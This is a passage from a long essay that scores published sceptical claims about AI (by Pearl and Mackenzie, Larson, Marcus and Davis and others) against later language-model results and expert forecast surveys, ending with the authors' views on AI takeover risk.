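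Discovering a cause that nobody has written about is harder. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) judged in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models* that models could answer questions from existing causal knowledge but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily. The theorem applies fully here, because a model that has only a table of measurements needs causal assumptions just as a statistician does. It can get some of them from what it has read, and agents can run statistical software. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning for data-science agents, suggests these agents are improving. GPT-6 came first in one set of results and fourth in another, while the older GPT-5.5 came eleventh in both.

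### The theorem and the forecast, scored separately

The mathematical claim *held*. Bareinboim and colleagues proved it under stated assumptions, and no language model's score could refute it.

The sentence containing "never" also *held*, but only because of its conditions. If a network answers a question about an intervention, a defender can reply that the network's data went beyond the first level or that it has a causal model after all, so the sentence predicts almost nothing.

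The unconditional claim that no network, however deep, can answer such questions from passively collected data *failed*. Text gathered from the web is passively collected, and networks trained on it can answer many questions about interventions and counterfactuals. GPT-3 did so in 2021, when it worked out what Superman would have done in Mr. Hug's place. The errors on CLadder show that models are unreliable at this, but the claim was that they couldn't do it at all. Pearl and Mackenzie could reply that by "data" they meant measurements. That would save the claim, but they were explaining the limits of deep learning to general readers and did not exclude text.

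Pearl and Mackenzie's description of the machines of 2018 *partly held*. It was true of networks that labelled photographs or translated sentences. But Pearl and Mackenzie also gave AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as an example of a first-level system. AlphaGo had learned partly by playing against itself, trying moves and seeing what happened. By the standard Pearl applied to reinforcement learning in 2023, it was above the first level.

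They also made a claim about their "mini-Turing test", in which a machine receives a simple story and has to answer causal questions about it. They argued that nobody could cheat by storing the answers, because ten yes-or-no variables allow about 30 million questions. A machine that passed would therefore, in their view, need a compact causal representation of the story. They were right about stored answers. But the classifier that scored 79.1% on CounterBench had neither a list of answers nor a causal model, so a machine can at least get most answers right without either. A full pass would require reliable answers to any causal question about the story. No model has clearly managed that, so the claim *cannot be scored* yet.

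## Guessing the best explanation: Erik Larson

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Larson borrowed Pearl's ladder and wrote that reaching general intelligence means finding the theories that would let machines climb it. He used "general intelligence" to mean the ability to handle the open-ended range of things people handle, such as conversations and errands. His main argument is about abduction, which is reasoning by guessing what would explain an observation.

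TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, a review of the book that includes an interview with Larson, explains it with a wet street. The same street can illustrate all three of the kinds of inference Larson discussed:

- Deduction applies a general rule to a case. Rain makes streets wet and it is raining, so the street is wet.
- Induction draws a general rule from cases. The street has been wet after every rainfall so far, so rain makes streets wet.
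- Abduction goes from an observation to a possible cause. The street is wet and rain would explain that, so perhaps it has rained.

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. In the TechTalks example, an observer tries to explain a wet road. Rain is a poor explanation because the sun is out and the sidewalk is dry. The observer then notices a tanker that washes roads, which is a better explanation.

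The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave abduction its logical form in the nineteenth century. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, divides it into generating possible explanations and selecting the best one. Selecting is partly arithmetic. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it rains on 20% of mornings, the tanker comes on 5%, and either one always leaves the street wet. If the street is wet, rain is four times as likely as the tanker. But if the pavement stays dry on 1% of rainy mornings and 90% of tanker mornings, a wet street with a dry pavement makes the tanker more than 20 times as likely as rain. Someone can only do this calculation after thinking of the tanker. Larson dismissed Bayesian networks, which automate such calculations, as "abduction in name only".

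### The argument

Larson thought people use abduction throughout daily life. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, one chapter of his book applies the three kinds of inference to a story about a man buying groceries. In a 2021 interview with Mind Matters, Larson said people use abduction when they go to the store for a gallon of milk.

An invented example shows what Larson meant. A shopper unloads his basket at the till, pats his pockets, says "Two minutes" and walks out to the car park. The cashier leaves his groceries on the counter because she guesses that his wallet is in the car. Nothing she saw proves this, and she may never have seen a customer do exactly this before.

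The book's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence requires abduction.
2. Machine learning performs only induction, and adding deduction to it does not produce abduction.
3. Nobody knows how to program abduction.
4. Current work is therefore not on a path to general intelligence.

Larson disputed that general AI was inevitable but thought it was possible. He said in FARSIGHT's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?* that people should eventually be able to develop general intelligence, since nature has.

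Larson was much more definite about methods. In the opening pages of *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that the inferences a system needs to read a newspaper or hold a basic conversation "cannot be programmed, learned, or engineered with our current knowledge of AI". He also wrote that attempts to combine deduction with induction were "always doomed to fail" in open-ended tasks such as understanding language.

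### How much counts as abduction

Larson's examples of abduction range widely. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, William Hasselberger's review in The New Atlantis, mentions Copernicus putting the Sun at the centre of the solar system and Edgar Allan Poe's detective Dupin concluding that an orangutan committed two murders. Larson also followed Peirce in thinking that even seeing an azalea as an azalea involves an abductive guess.

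The azalea example is a problem for Larson's argument, because phone apps could already name plants from photographs in 2021. If naming an azalea takes abduction, then machine learning could already do some abduction when the book came out. If the apps did it without abduction, machines might also do other things on Larson's list without it. He could reply that the app only attaches a label and doesn't see a plant, but that would not identify anything the app fails to do.

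Hasselberger objected on different grounds, arguing that abduction is not the core of common sense. People start conversations for many reasons, some of which they discover only while talking, and he thought nobody could follow *Othello* without knowing firsthand what jealousy and betrayal are like. Abduction, by contrast, has a definite goal. Hasselberger wrote that one could imagine training an algorithm to reach it, which turned out to be a good guess.

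### Whether inductive training allows only induction

Larson gave two main reasons for thinking that learning from data is too limited. A system can use only the clues in its data, and it gives most weight to the clues that appear often. It should therefore do badly with sarcasm, which is rarer than literal speech and isn't a property of any particular word. His example was someone who posts "Get me some sunscreen!" during a blizzard. A sensible advertising system would offer this person heated socks. He told TechTalks that in data-driven systems the inferences "have to be in the data", and that many human inferences are not.

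This argument confuses how developers train a network with what the network can do afterwards. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce errors, but it doesn't dictate what kind of calculation the network performs. Suppose a medical case report in the training text describes a patient's symptoms for three pages and names the disease in the last line. A network can sometimes predict the name just from which words tend to occur together, but it will predict it more often if it works out which disease would explain all the symptoms. Training therefore favours any calculation that does this.

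Larson's own remark about nature supports the same conclusion. Natural selection keeps whatever worked in the past and forms no hypotheses, yet it produced people, who form them. The comparison with language models is imperfect, because evolution worked on animals that lived in the world and language models started from text. But evolution shows that a process that doesn't reason abductively can produce abductive reasoners.

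*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested this directly in a small experiment. Researchers trained GPT-4o on descriptions of made-up chatbots and their habits, without any sample conversations. When they then showed it replies typical of one of these chatbots, it could work out the name in at least one case. The training data gave the habits that went with each name, but no example of getting from a reply back to a name. The answer was "in the data" only in the sense that it followed from the descriptions, just as Dupin's conclusion that the killer was an orangutan followed from his clues.

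Larson argued that induction and deduction can't be combined to produce abduction, because the three types of inference are formally distinct. They are distinct as forms of argument, but a machine can use learned associations to suggest causes, work out what each would imply, and drop those that don't fit the facts. That amounts to generating and selecting explanations, even if each step on its own is only induction or deduction.

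### Choosing between two explanations

The best-known test of everyday abduction is αNLI, which *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula et al., 2019) introduced two years before Larson's book. Each item gives two observations from a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In an invented example, Ana leaves a cake on the table and goes out, and when she returns the empty plate is on the floor. The two explanations are "Ana's dog got into the kitchen" and "Ana's dog was at the vet". Random guessing would score 50%.

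| Solver | Year | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best model, based on BERT | 2019 | 68.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2025 | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, answering directly | 2026 | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, writing out its reasoning | 2026 | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, answering directly | 2026 | 94.0% |
| People (majority vote of three) | 2019 | 91.4% |

The Llama score is from *Abductive Computational Systems* (2025), which gave the model no training on the task. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), the source of the 2026 scores, used only 50 of the items. With a sample that small, Gemini's 94% could easily be six or seven points off, so it doesn't show that Gemini beats people. The items have also been public since 2019.

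Even without those problems, αNLI would be a fairly weak test of Larson's argument. A decision program called Jev, which isn't a language model, scored 86.7% on the same items but fell well behind on longer cases. As with the Winograd schemas, a system may be able to choose between two short answers without much of the ability the test is supposed to measure. The test also supplies the explanations, and Larson thought coming up with them was the mysterious part.

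One result in *AbductionBench* favours Larson. Salimi and colleagues gave models evidence about cyberattacks over four to six turns and asked after each turn which group was responsible. The models rarely changed their first answer. Larson had told FARSIGHT that abduction means continually correcting a hypothesis as new observations come in, like the person who gives up on rain after noticing the dry pavement. However, Salimi and colleagues had switched off the models' built-in reasoning for this test, or set it to the minimum for Gemini, so the same models might revise their answers more in normal use.

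### Difficult diagnoses

Diagnosis is a better test because doctors have to come up with possible explanations themselves instead of choosing between two. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. Each began with a short summary, and the doctor or AI then had to ask for any further details, order tests, and name the disease.

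Experienced physicians got 20% right on average. A system that used OpenAI's o3 to simulate a panel of doctors got 80%, or 85.5% when configured for maximum accuracy.

The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. They were generalists working without colleagues, reference books or search engines, and the journal prints these cases because they are puzzling. Some of the cases may also have been in o3's training data. A fairer comparison would probably narrow the gap a good deal. But if language models couldn't do abduction in any useful sense, they would be unlikely to come close to the doctors, let alone get four times as many cases right.

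The models still miss many diagnoses. On 50 published cases in *AbductionBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna named the right disease 62% of the time when it answered directly and 66% when it wrote out its reasoning. Salimi and colleagues didn't test physicians on these cases, so it is hard to say how good these scores are.

### Where the seeds came from

The worry about published answers doesn't apply to one discovery in cryptography, because nobody had published the answer. Elliptic-curve cryptography is a widely used way of securing messages and proving identity online. For a US standard adopted in 2000, the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied curves generated from "seed" numbers and never explained where the seeds came from. Some people suspected the agency had picked seeds that gave it a secret way in. An NSA employee recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, and people spent years trying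 to find it.

In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, Anthropic (October 2026) announced that an internal version of Claude had found the source of the seeds in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator that the NSA had started from the computer's clock, which makes a deliberate back door much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

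This is abduction much as Peirce described it, since the puzzling numbers are what anybody would expect if the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is also unusually easy to check. Each seed is 160 bits long, so it has about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible values. Even someone who tried a thousand trillion combinations of generator and starting time would have less than one chance in 10³³ of matching a given seed by luck.

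A defender of Larson could fairly say that the idea was in the training text, since programmers often start random number generators from the clock, and that the rest was trial and error by computer. The guess is also much less original than Copernicus's. But the people who looked for a joke phrase knew about clocks too, and Larson didn't reserve abduction for geniuses. He said it takes abduction to buy milk. There is a better reason for caution: Anthropic chose which success to announce, so this case shows that a model can make such a guess but not how often it fails.

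### A proof that was not in the text

Larson wrote in 2026 that language models capture human language so that it can be "appropriately regurgitated later". This is close to the common claim that models only recombine text from their training data.

The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a good counterexample. The conjecture implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. It had been open for many years when the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it in early November 2026. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026), the startup's research system, which ran an Anthropic model that isn't public, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the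 conjecture is named after, reported that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

The proof did not appear in any text the model had processed. Like most proofs by people, it can be described as a recombination of known ideas. But if recombining ideas can settle a question that specialists had failed to settle, we can infer little from that description about what a model can't do.

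The proof is weaker evidence about abduction. Finding it probably involved a lot of guessing about which intermediate results might help, but mathematics has fixed rules, and Larson had always accepted that machines do well in worlds "closed by rules". A computer can also check each step of a proof, but there is no similar check for a guess about a shopper who has walked out of the store.

### Whether someone has to program it

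Larson was right that nobody knew how to program abduction. He told Mind Matters in December 2021 that there had been "essentially no progress" on it, and there is still no accepted theory of it. Salimi and colleagues found that researchers don't agree on what the word covers.

But nobody wrote rules for o3 to diagnose a rare disease or for Claude to think of the clock. The models acquired these abilities through training. Some researchers now train models for abduction on purpose. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, which needs a way of rewarding good explanations but not a theory of how to produce them. Children also learn to guess at explanations without anyone teaching them a theory of how to do it.

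Larson anticipated this objection when he wrote that the necessary inferences could not be "programmed, learned, or engineered", but he was wrong that they could not be learned.

### What Larson says now

In his 2026 essay *After AI*, Larson accepts that AI has made "a quantum jump" in his own field, language processing. He attributes it to very large amounts of computing power and text, along with backpropagation and attention. Backpropagation is the decades-old method of working out how to adjust each parameter. Google researchers made attention, which he calls "a tweak", the basis of a new kind of network in 2017.

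This account is hard to reconcile with his book. Backpropagation and attention were both available when he wrote that current knowledge was not enough for machines to learn to hold a basic conversation. A tweak also falls short of the major scientific breakthrough that he said the jump to common sense would probably need.

Larson is part of a class action against Anthropic, which he says trained its model on his book. He says the model then "impressively" answered the hard language questions he had included in it as challenges for AI. Training on the book makes its questions a poor test. His main complaint is that the success taught us nothing about how people think. That may well be true, but it concerns the science and doesn't settle what the machines can do.

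In April, Larson (2026) argued in *The Top 5 Misconceptions About AI Right Now* that the field has bypassed the grounding problem without solving it. This is the problem of how a word such as "cup" comes to refer to the cup on the table. In his view, text and pictures record a world that other people have already interpreted, and collecting more of them doesn't connect a machine to the things themselves. Infants, by contrast, learn about support and containment from fairly little experience of handling objects and seeing what happens.

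Larson cites robots and self-driving cars as evidence, saying that they don't work. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities, so his claim about cars can only be true if he means that they don't yet work everywhere.

In the same essay, Larson makes the more useful claim that a model's answers should get worse when a physical situation is slightly unfamiliar, such as a container with its opening in an odd place. He doesn't report any tests of this. In 2024, o1-preview wrongly answered Davis's question about an astronaut on the far side of the Moon, which fits Larson's prediction. Scores from late 2026 on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games count against it, although those games take place on a screen.

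Larson has also written *Augmented Human Intelligence* with the investor Chee-We Ng, which he expects MIT Press to publish in January 2027. Penguin Random House's description of the book repeats his earlier claim that today's models rely on "statistical induction at scale" and do not grasp meaning, consequence or purpose.

### Scoring the argument

Larson claimed that, with the knowledge of the time, machines could not learn to read a newspaper or hold a basic conversation. That claim *failed*. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two years after the book came out, and Larson's own account of how it became possible includes no new science. He presented conversation as something machines would be unable to do, so this report scores that claim by the rules used for the other books, although he could say he meant a conversation in which the machine truly understands.

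"Machine learning is only induction" fairly describes how developers trained most systems in 2021. It *failed* as a limit on what trained systems can do, and the best evidence is the diagnoses and the seeds. The claim that combining induction with deduction was doomed in open-ended tasks also *failed*, at least for understanding language, Larson's main example.

The statement that nobody knows how to program abduction *held*, though it turned out to matter much less than he thought.

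Larson's conclusion that current work is not on a path to general intelligence *cannot be scored* yet. People disagree on what would count as general intelligence, and even if it arrives, it may not come from today's methods. His statement that general AI is not inevitable can never be scored, because even its arrival would not show that it had been inevitable.

Test results also can't count against the view that a machine which gives the right explanation still isn't really doing abduction. Floridi and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this view, arguing that language models only appear to reason this way because the human texts they learned from are full of such reasoning. That could be true whether a model gets every diagnosis right or every diagnosis wrong.

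Most of what Larson says about grounding has the same problem, but his prediction about unfamiliar physical situations can be tested. Someone could write a few hundred new questions about oddly shaped jugs and badly balanced shelves, keep them private, and give them to both people and models.

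## The scores compared, and how other experts' forecasts did

The verdicts so far cover 39 claims. Most come from the six books, and the rest from closely related papers and essays by the same authors.

| Book | Claim | Kind | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levesque | Passing the pronoun test takes common sense | Test | Failed |
| Levesque | More training data will not help with unfamiliar cases | Method | Partly held |
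| Pearl and Mackenzie | Seeing, doing and imagining are provably different levels | In principle | Held |
| Pearl and Mackenzie | Deep learning with only first-level data and no causal model will never answer questions about interventions | Method | Held |
| Pearl and Mackenzie | No network, however deep, can answer them from passively collected data | Method | Failed |
| Pearl and Mackenzie | The learning machines of 2018 are on the lowest level | Status | Partly held |
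| Pearl and Mackenzie | Passing a causal quiz about a story takes a causal model | Test | Cannot be scored yet |
| Marcus and Davis | Deep learning can't begin to work out who "she" is | Method | Failed |
| Marcus and Davis | No AI reliably answers questions like those about the wallet | Status | Held |
| Marcus and Davis | Asking Alexa to compare newspapers or check a patient's charts is fantasy for now | Status | Held |
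| Marcus and Davis | Nobody can yet automate the reading of contracts, articles and reports | Status | Held |
| Marcus and Davis | "Not" is surprisingly hard for deep learning | Status | Held |
| Marcus and Davis | Translation programs make mistakes a person would not | Status | Held |
| Marcus and Davis | Robust machine reading is fairly distant | Timing | Partly held |
| Marcus and Davis | Deep learning will not solve reading | Method | Failed |
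| Marcus and Davis | You can't ask deep learning what would have happened otherwise | Method | Failed |
| Marcus and Davis (2020 essays) | Larger networks will keep making basic errors | Method | Failed |
| Marcus and Davis | More data and larger networks will not make AI trustworthy | Method | Held |
| Marcus and Davis | Trustworthy AI needs explicit symbols and rules | Method | Partly held |
| Marcus and Davis | Translation errors will continue while the basic algorithm stays the same | Method | Partly held |
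| Mitchell | Translation programs garble a simple story | Status | Held |
| Mitchell | No system has a general ability to abstract and make analogies | Status | Held |
| Mitchell | Machines have not crossed the barrier of meaning | Status | Cannot be scored |
| Mitchell | Right answers can come from shortcuts | Test | Held |
| Mitchell | Human-level AI is far away | Timing | Cannot be scored yet |
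| Wooldridge | Machines don't translate as well as people | Status | Held |
| Wooldridge | Machines can't explain what is going on in a picture | Status | Held |
| Wooldridge | Machines can't write interesting stories | Status | Held |
| Wooldridge | Human-level translation is a long way off | Timing | Partly held |
| Wooldridge | Explaining pictures is a long way off | Timing | Failed (probably) |
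| Wooldridge | Interesting stories are a long way off | Timing | Cannot be scored |
| Wooldridge | Larger networks and more data will not be enough to translate Proust | Method | Failed |
| Wooldridge | Understanding a picture takes memories of one's own | In principle | Cannot be scored |
| Larson | With current knowledge, machines can't learn to hold a basic conversation | Method | Failed |
| Larson | Machine learning can do only induction | Method | Failed |
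| Larson | Combining induction with deduction is doomed in open-ended tasks | Method | Failed |
| Larson | Nobody knows how to program abduction | Status | Held |
| Larson | Current work is not on a path to general intelligence | Method | Cannot be scored yet |
| Larson | General AI is not inevitable | In principle | Cannot be scored |

By kind of claim, the totals are:

| Kind | Held | Partly held | Failed | Cannot be scored |
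| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status report | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Method claim | 2 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Timing claim | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Claim about a test | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claim in principle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The status reports did well, as expected, but they were easy to get right. An author who types a question into a product and prints the answer can hardly be wrong about that product. Three of the eleven reports also make much the same observation about translation programs. The two exceptions made claims that went beyond what a product visibly did. One placed AlphaGo on the ladder of causation, and the other was about inner understanding.

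Most of the claims that held were status reports. Of the 26 claims that were not status reports, 4 held, 5 partly held, 11 failed and 6 cannot be scored.

Most method claims failed, which was also expected. Most of the failed claims were that networks can't do something at all, so one network that does it imperfectly refutes them. The claim about trustworthy AI held because it is about reliability, which is much harder to achieve. The other method claim that held did so only because of its conditions.

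Nearly all of the nine failures share the assumption that a network trained on data would pick up surface patterns but not the knowledge and reasoning that people bring to a text. It would be just as reasonable to count these failures as one large mistake. Four of the six books made this assumption, and Marcus and Davis applied it to more examples than the others did. Mitchell has no failures, largely because she described what systems did and seldom said what a method would never do.

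The evidence for the expected pattern is weaker for claims in principle. Two of the three can't be scored, and the exception is a theorem, which can be proved or disproved without observing machines. But Pearl and Mackenzie's two statements about what networks can't learn from data could also count as claims in principle. With those included, two of the five held, one failed and two can't be scored, so the pattern disappears.

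Percentages calculated from these tables would not mean much, because the claims were chosen in 2026, when the outcomes were known, and people remember and quote the specific claims that went wrong. A random sample of sentences from the six books would probably contain far more true ones, since much of any popular science book is explanation.

### Stuart Russell's missing breakthroughs

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is a useful comparison because he thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and argued this in a popular book, *Human Compatible* (2019). In it, he described four problems that researchers still had to solve to reach human-level AI. He thought there might be others, "but not very many more". He mentions his plan to watch the 2018 World Cup final, so he wrote at least part of the chapter in July 2018, seven months before GPT-2.

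The first problem was language and common sense. Russell wrote that programs could extract simple information from clearly stated facts, but could not answer questions that needed long chains of reasoning over several sources. One of his examples was a school science question about whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass is the best surface for a roller-skate race. To answer it, a machine has to know that the people will be wearing the skates and that "best" means best for skating. He added that the answer might change depending on who organised the race.

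Russell saw a problem here, because reading takes knowledge and most knowledge comes from reading. From 2010 to 2018, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to get around this with NELL, a program that read the web and used what it learned to read more. It collected over 120 million beliefs but assigned high confidence to only 3% of them. People had to remove the nonsense, such as the belief that Nepal is also known as the United States. Russell thought the basic idea was right, and that starting with a good deal of hand-coded knowledge would help.

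Russell's description of the technology *held*. His view that language was one of the problems needing a conceptual breakthrough *failed*, by the standard applied to Wooldridge. Next-token prediction on a huge scale is hard to count as the missing breakthrough, because GPT-2 already worked that way when the book came out and GPT-3 had much the same design. Russell could say he meant "real, rather than superficial, understanding" of language, which he asked for in the getAbstract interview *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*. That version can't be scored unless he says what a system with only superficial understanding would get wrong.

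The second problem was cumulative learning, in which each discovery builds on earlier ones. Russell wrote that machines were "a very long way" from matching the scientific community at this, or even one person over a lifetime. This timing claim *cannot be scored* in full yet. No machine matched the scientific community within five years, so the claim did not fail, but it could turn out to have only partly held.

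Russell also dismissed the idea of deriving a scientific theory directly from all the raw sensory data people have ever experienced. Nobody has tried that. Language models start from text, in which people have already named and explained concepts such as mass and charge. Russell had seen how valuable this could be, writing that a machine that really understood language could skip tens of thousands of years of learning.

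The other two problems were discovering useful actions and managing one's own thinking. For the first, Russell wanted a robot to discover that standing up is worth doing without a trainer who rewards it for raising its head. For the second, he wanted a machine that could choose among many kinds of mental step, whereas AlphaGo repeats one kind millions of times. Both *held* as descriptions of 2019. Whether they needed new breakthroughs *cannot be scored* yet. Reasoning models now plan and check long pieces of work, which looks like progress on the second problem, but their results on language tasks are weak evidence about whether a robot could discover useful actions.

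Russell was more careful than most of the six books' authors about ruling out progress. He recounted how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in a 1933 speech. The next day Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But Russell also wrote that human-level AI was not a matter of "more data, and bigger computers", and on language he made roughly the same mistake as Wooldridge and as Marcus and Davis.

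### Dates for human-level AI

Russell's timeline for superintelligent AI was "say, eighty years", which he called considerably more conservative than the typical researcher's, but it was not unusual among the field's best-known people. For *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) interviewed 23 of them between February and August 2018. They included Russell, Pearl, Marcus, and three researchers who did much of the work behind deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Ford asked each for the year by which human-level AI would be at least 50% likely.

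Five declined. The other 18 gave these years:

| Range | Guesses |
| --- | --- |
| Before 2050 | 2029, 2036, 2038, 2040 |
| 2050 to 2100 | 2068 (three people), 2080, 2088, 2098 (two people) |
| After 2100 | 2118 (three people), 2168 (two people), 2188, 2200 |

The mean guess is 2099 and the median is 2093. Only two people let Ford print their names beside their guesses: Ray Kurzweil, who said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said 2200. The other guesses are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether the developers of deep learning expected human-level AI sooner than its critics did.

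None of these guesses can be scored yet, because the earliest date is still more than two years away. A single arrival date would not refute a 50% forecast anyway, since someone who says 2068 thinks an earlier date is as likely as a later one. But 14 of the 18 dates were at least 50 years away, so Mitchell's view that human-level AI was far off was common in 2018.

Larger surveys gave somewhat earlier dates. AI Impacts, a research group that collects such forecasts, lists a 50% date of 2074 from a 2018 survey of 164 people at AI conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2022 paper, reports a 50% date of 2060 from a survey run in late 2019.

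### What researchers expected of particular tasks

Forecasts for narrower tasks are more useful here because machines have now done some of those tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey went to 1,634 people in the spring of 2016, and 352 replied. Grace ran it again in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents from six conferences and journals, a response rate of 15%.

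In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 forecasts with what had happened by 2023. His medians for the 2016 forecasts differ from the published ones by up to seven years on the tasks below, apparently because he summarised the answers differently, so the table gives both.

| Task | 2016 median, published | 2016 median, Alexander | 2022 median, Alexander | Reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
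| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | 2023 | 2027 | 2025 at the latest |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2051 | 2027 | Probably by 2026 |
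| Think up and prove theorems good enough for top journals | 2059 | 2066 | 2037 | Not clearly |

The first three dates in the last column are Alexander's, and he calls this kind of grading "hard and subjective". Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 forecasts for AI Impacts, gave a similar warning about his own judgements. Scorers did disagree, and one reader who commented on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* had counted translation as achieved after a few quick tests of ChatGPT, and was surprised that the post did not count the history essay.

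Alexander had not counted translation as achieved by 2023. The 2025 date rests on that year's WMT results, which included Czech, Chinese and Arabic, the survey's examples of difficult languages. The Putnam date is an inference, since a system that can prove conjectures specialists have failed to prove should be able to solve contest problems with known answers. The last task is harder to judge because it includes choosing which theorems to prove, and doing so routinely.

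The 2016 panel was a little too cautious about the abilities the six books discuss. Alexander found that its forecasts were too early on six tasks and too late on six, but several of the tasks that came sooner than expected involved language or programming, while the overdue ones included folding laundry and beating people at *StarCraft* and *Angry Birds*. His most striking example is the history essay, which he says the panel predicted exactly, but the published median is three years later than the one he gives.

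The 2022 panel did much worse. By 2023, nine of its milestones had been reached, all earlier than its median forecasts and some before the survey had gone out. Alexander's judges credited five of the nine to ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey ended. The panel had expected those five to take four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that many respondents had a sense of how far off a hard problem should sound, such as five or ten years, and gave about the same number whenever they were asked, rather than forecasting a date. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical median date moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if respondents had always given the same number of years. If he is right, the 2016 panel did well partly because its usual number happened to fit.

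The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain this gap. When asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, respondents gave a date 17 years away, but when asked how likely this was by certain years, they gave answers that implied 34 years.

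Experts' forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task moved earlier after ChatGPT. The year by which they gave this even odds was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey, and 2047 in the 2023 survey. But the median dates for the 32 individual tasks that the surveys repeated moved by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later.

Even in 2023, researchers expected AI to take another 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics without further human help. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in November 2026 appears to meet that description, about 24 years early.

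### How much of the error the field shared

The sceptics' errors about timing, such as Marcus and Davis's "fairly distant", were common in their field. The researchers who replied in 2022 had an advantage over nearly all the books, because GPT-3 had been out for two years. They still thought that tasks ChatGPT would do within months were years away.

The 2016 survey counts slightly against the books. Its panel predicted that AI would write good school essays, translate decently and answer open questions sensibly within about ten years. A reader who relied on the survey would have been better prepared for ChatGPT than one who relied on *Rebooting AI* or *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, even if the panel was partly lucky.

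It is harder to say how many researchers shared the books' doubts about deep learning, because Grace's milestone questions were about when machines would do something, not which method would work. Ford's interviews give some idea. He described most of the people he spoke to, apart from the leading figures in deep learning, as agnostics or critics. He wrote that they would probably call deep learning one useful tool and say that further progress also needed ideas from elsewhere in AI. Russell's view was similar. Some researchers disagreed, and the people who paid to train GPT-3 evidently expected more from scaling.

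The belief that deep learning would not be enough was therefore respectable and fairly widespread, and it could still prove true for human-level AI. Some sceptics went much further, claiming that deep learning "can't even begin" to resolve a pronoun, or that machines could not learn to hold a conversation with current knowledge. Neither the surveys nor Russell's book shows that other researchers generally held such strong views, so it seems to have been mainly the sceptics who made this part of the error.

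Russell is the clearest evidence that people worried about AI also underestimated language models, though he is only one person. The 2023 survey suggests that others did too. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the survey also produced the 27-year forecast for mathematics. The published averages don't show whether the worried respondents expected faster progress than the rest.

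## What the books said about AI risk, and what those views rested on

Russell thought language would require a conceptual breakthrough and still warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The six books made similar mistakes about language, but most told readers not to worry much about machines taking over. They gave several reasons, and the progress of language models counts against some much more than others.

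### Six verdicts on risk

Marcus and Davis were the most direct, writing in *Rebooting AI* that their biggest fear was that "our aspirations for AI will exceed our grasp", not that machines would wipe people out or turn them into paper clips. The paper clip example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) persuaded many readers to take the danger seriously. In a video for Big Think, Marcus retold the story of a machine that is rewarded for making paper clips, runs out of metal, and starts using people because their bodies contain a little. He said this was not "a realistic terror" and that people were scared of the wrong things.

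Mitchell put superintelligence "far down the list" of near-term worries about AI. The qualifier "near-term" matters because she also thought human-level AI was far away. Her more pressing concerns, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*, included hackers who trick AI systems, social bias in programs such as face recognition, and unethical uses of data. Her book opens with a more frightened colleague, Hofstadter, telling Google's researchers at a 2014 meeting that he was afraid their ambitions would turn human beings into "relics".

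According to *Real and Artificial Intelligence*, Levesque thought people exaggerated the danger of a machine takeover and should not rank it with pollution or overpopulation. He wrote that producing a superintelligent machine by accident would be "like inadvertently putting a man on the moon". But he did worry about machines that act without a person in control. Marshall quotes his warning that developers should not give "the autonomy appropriate only for agents of common sense" to systems that cope only with normal circumstances.

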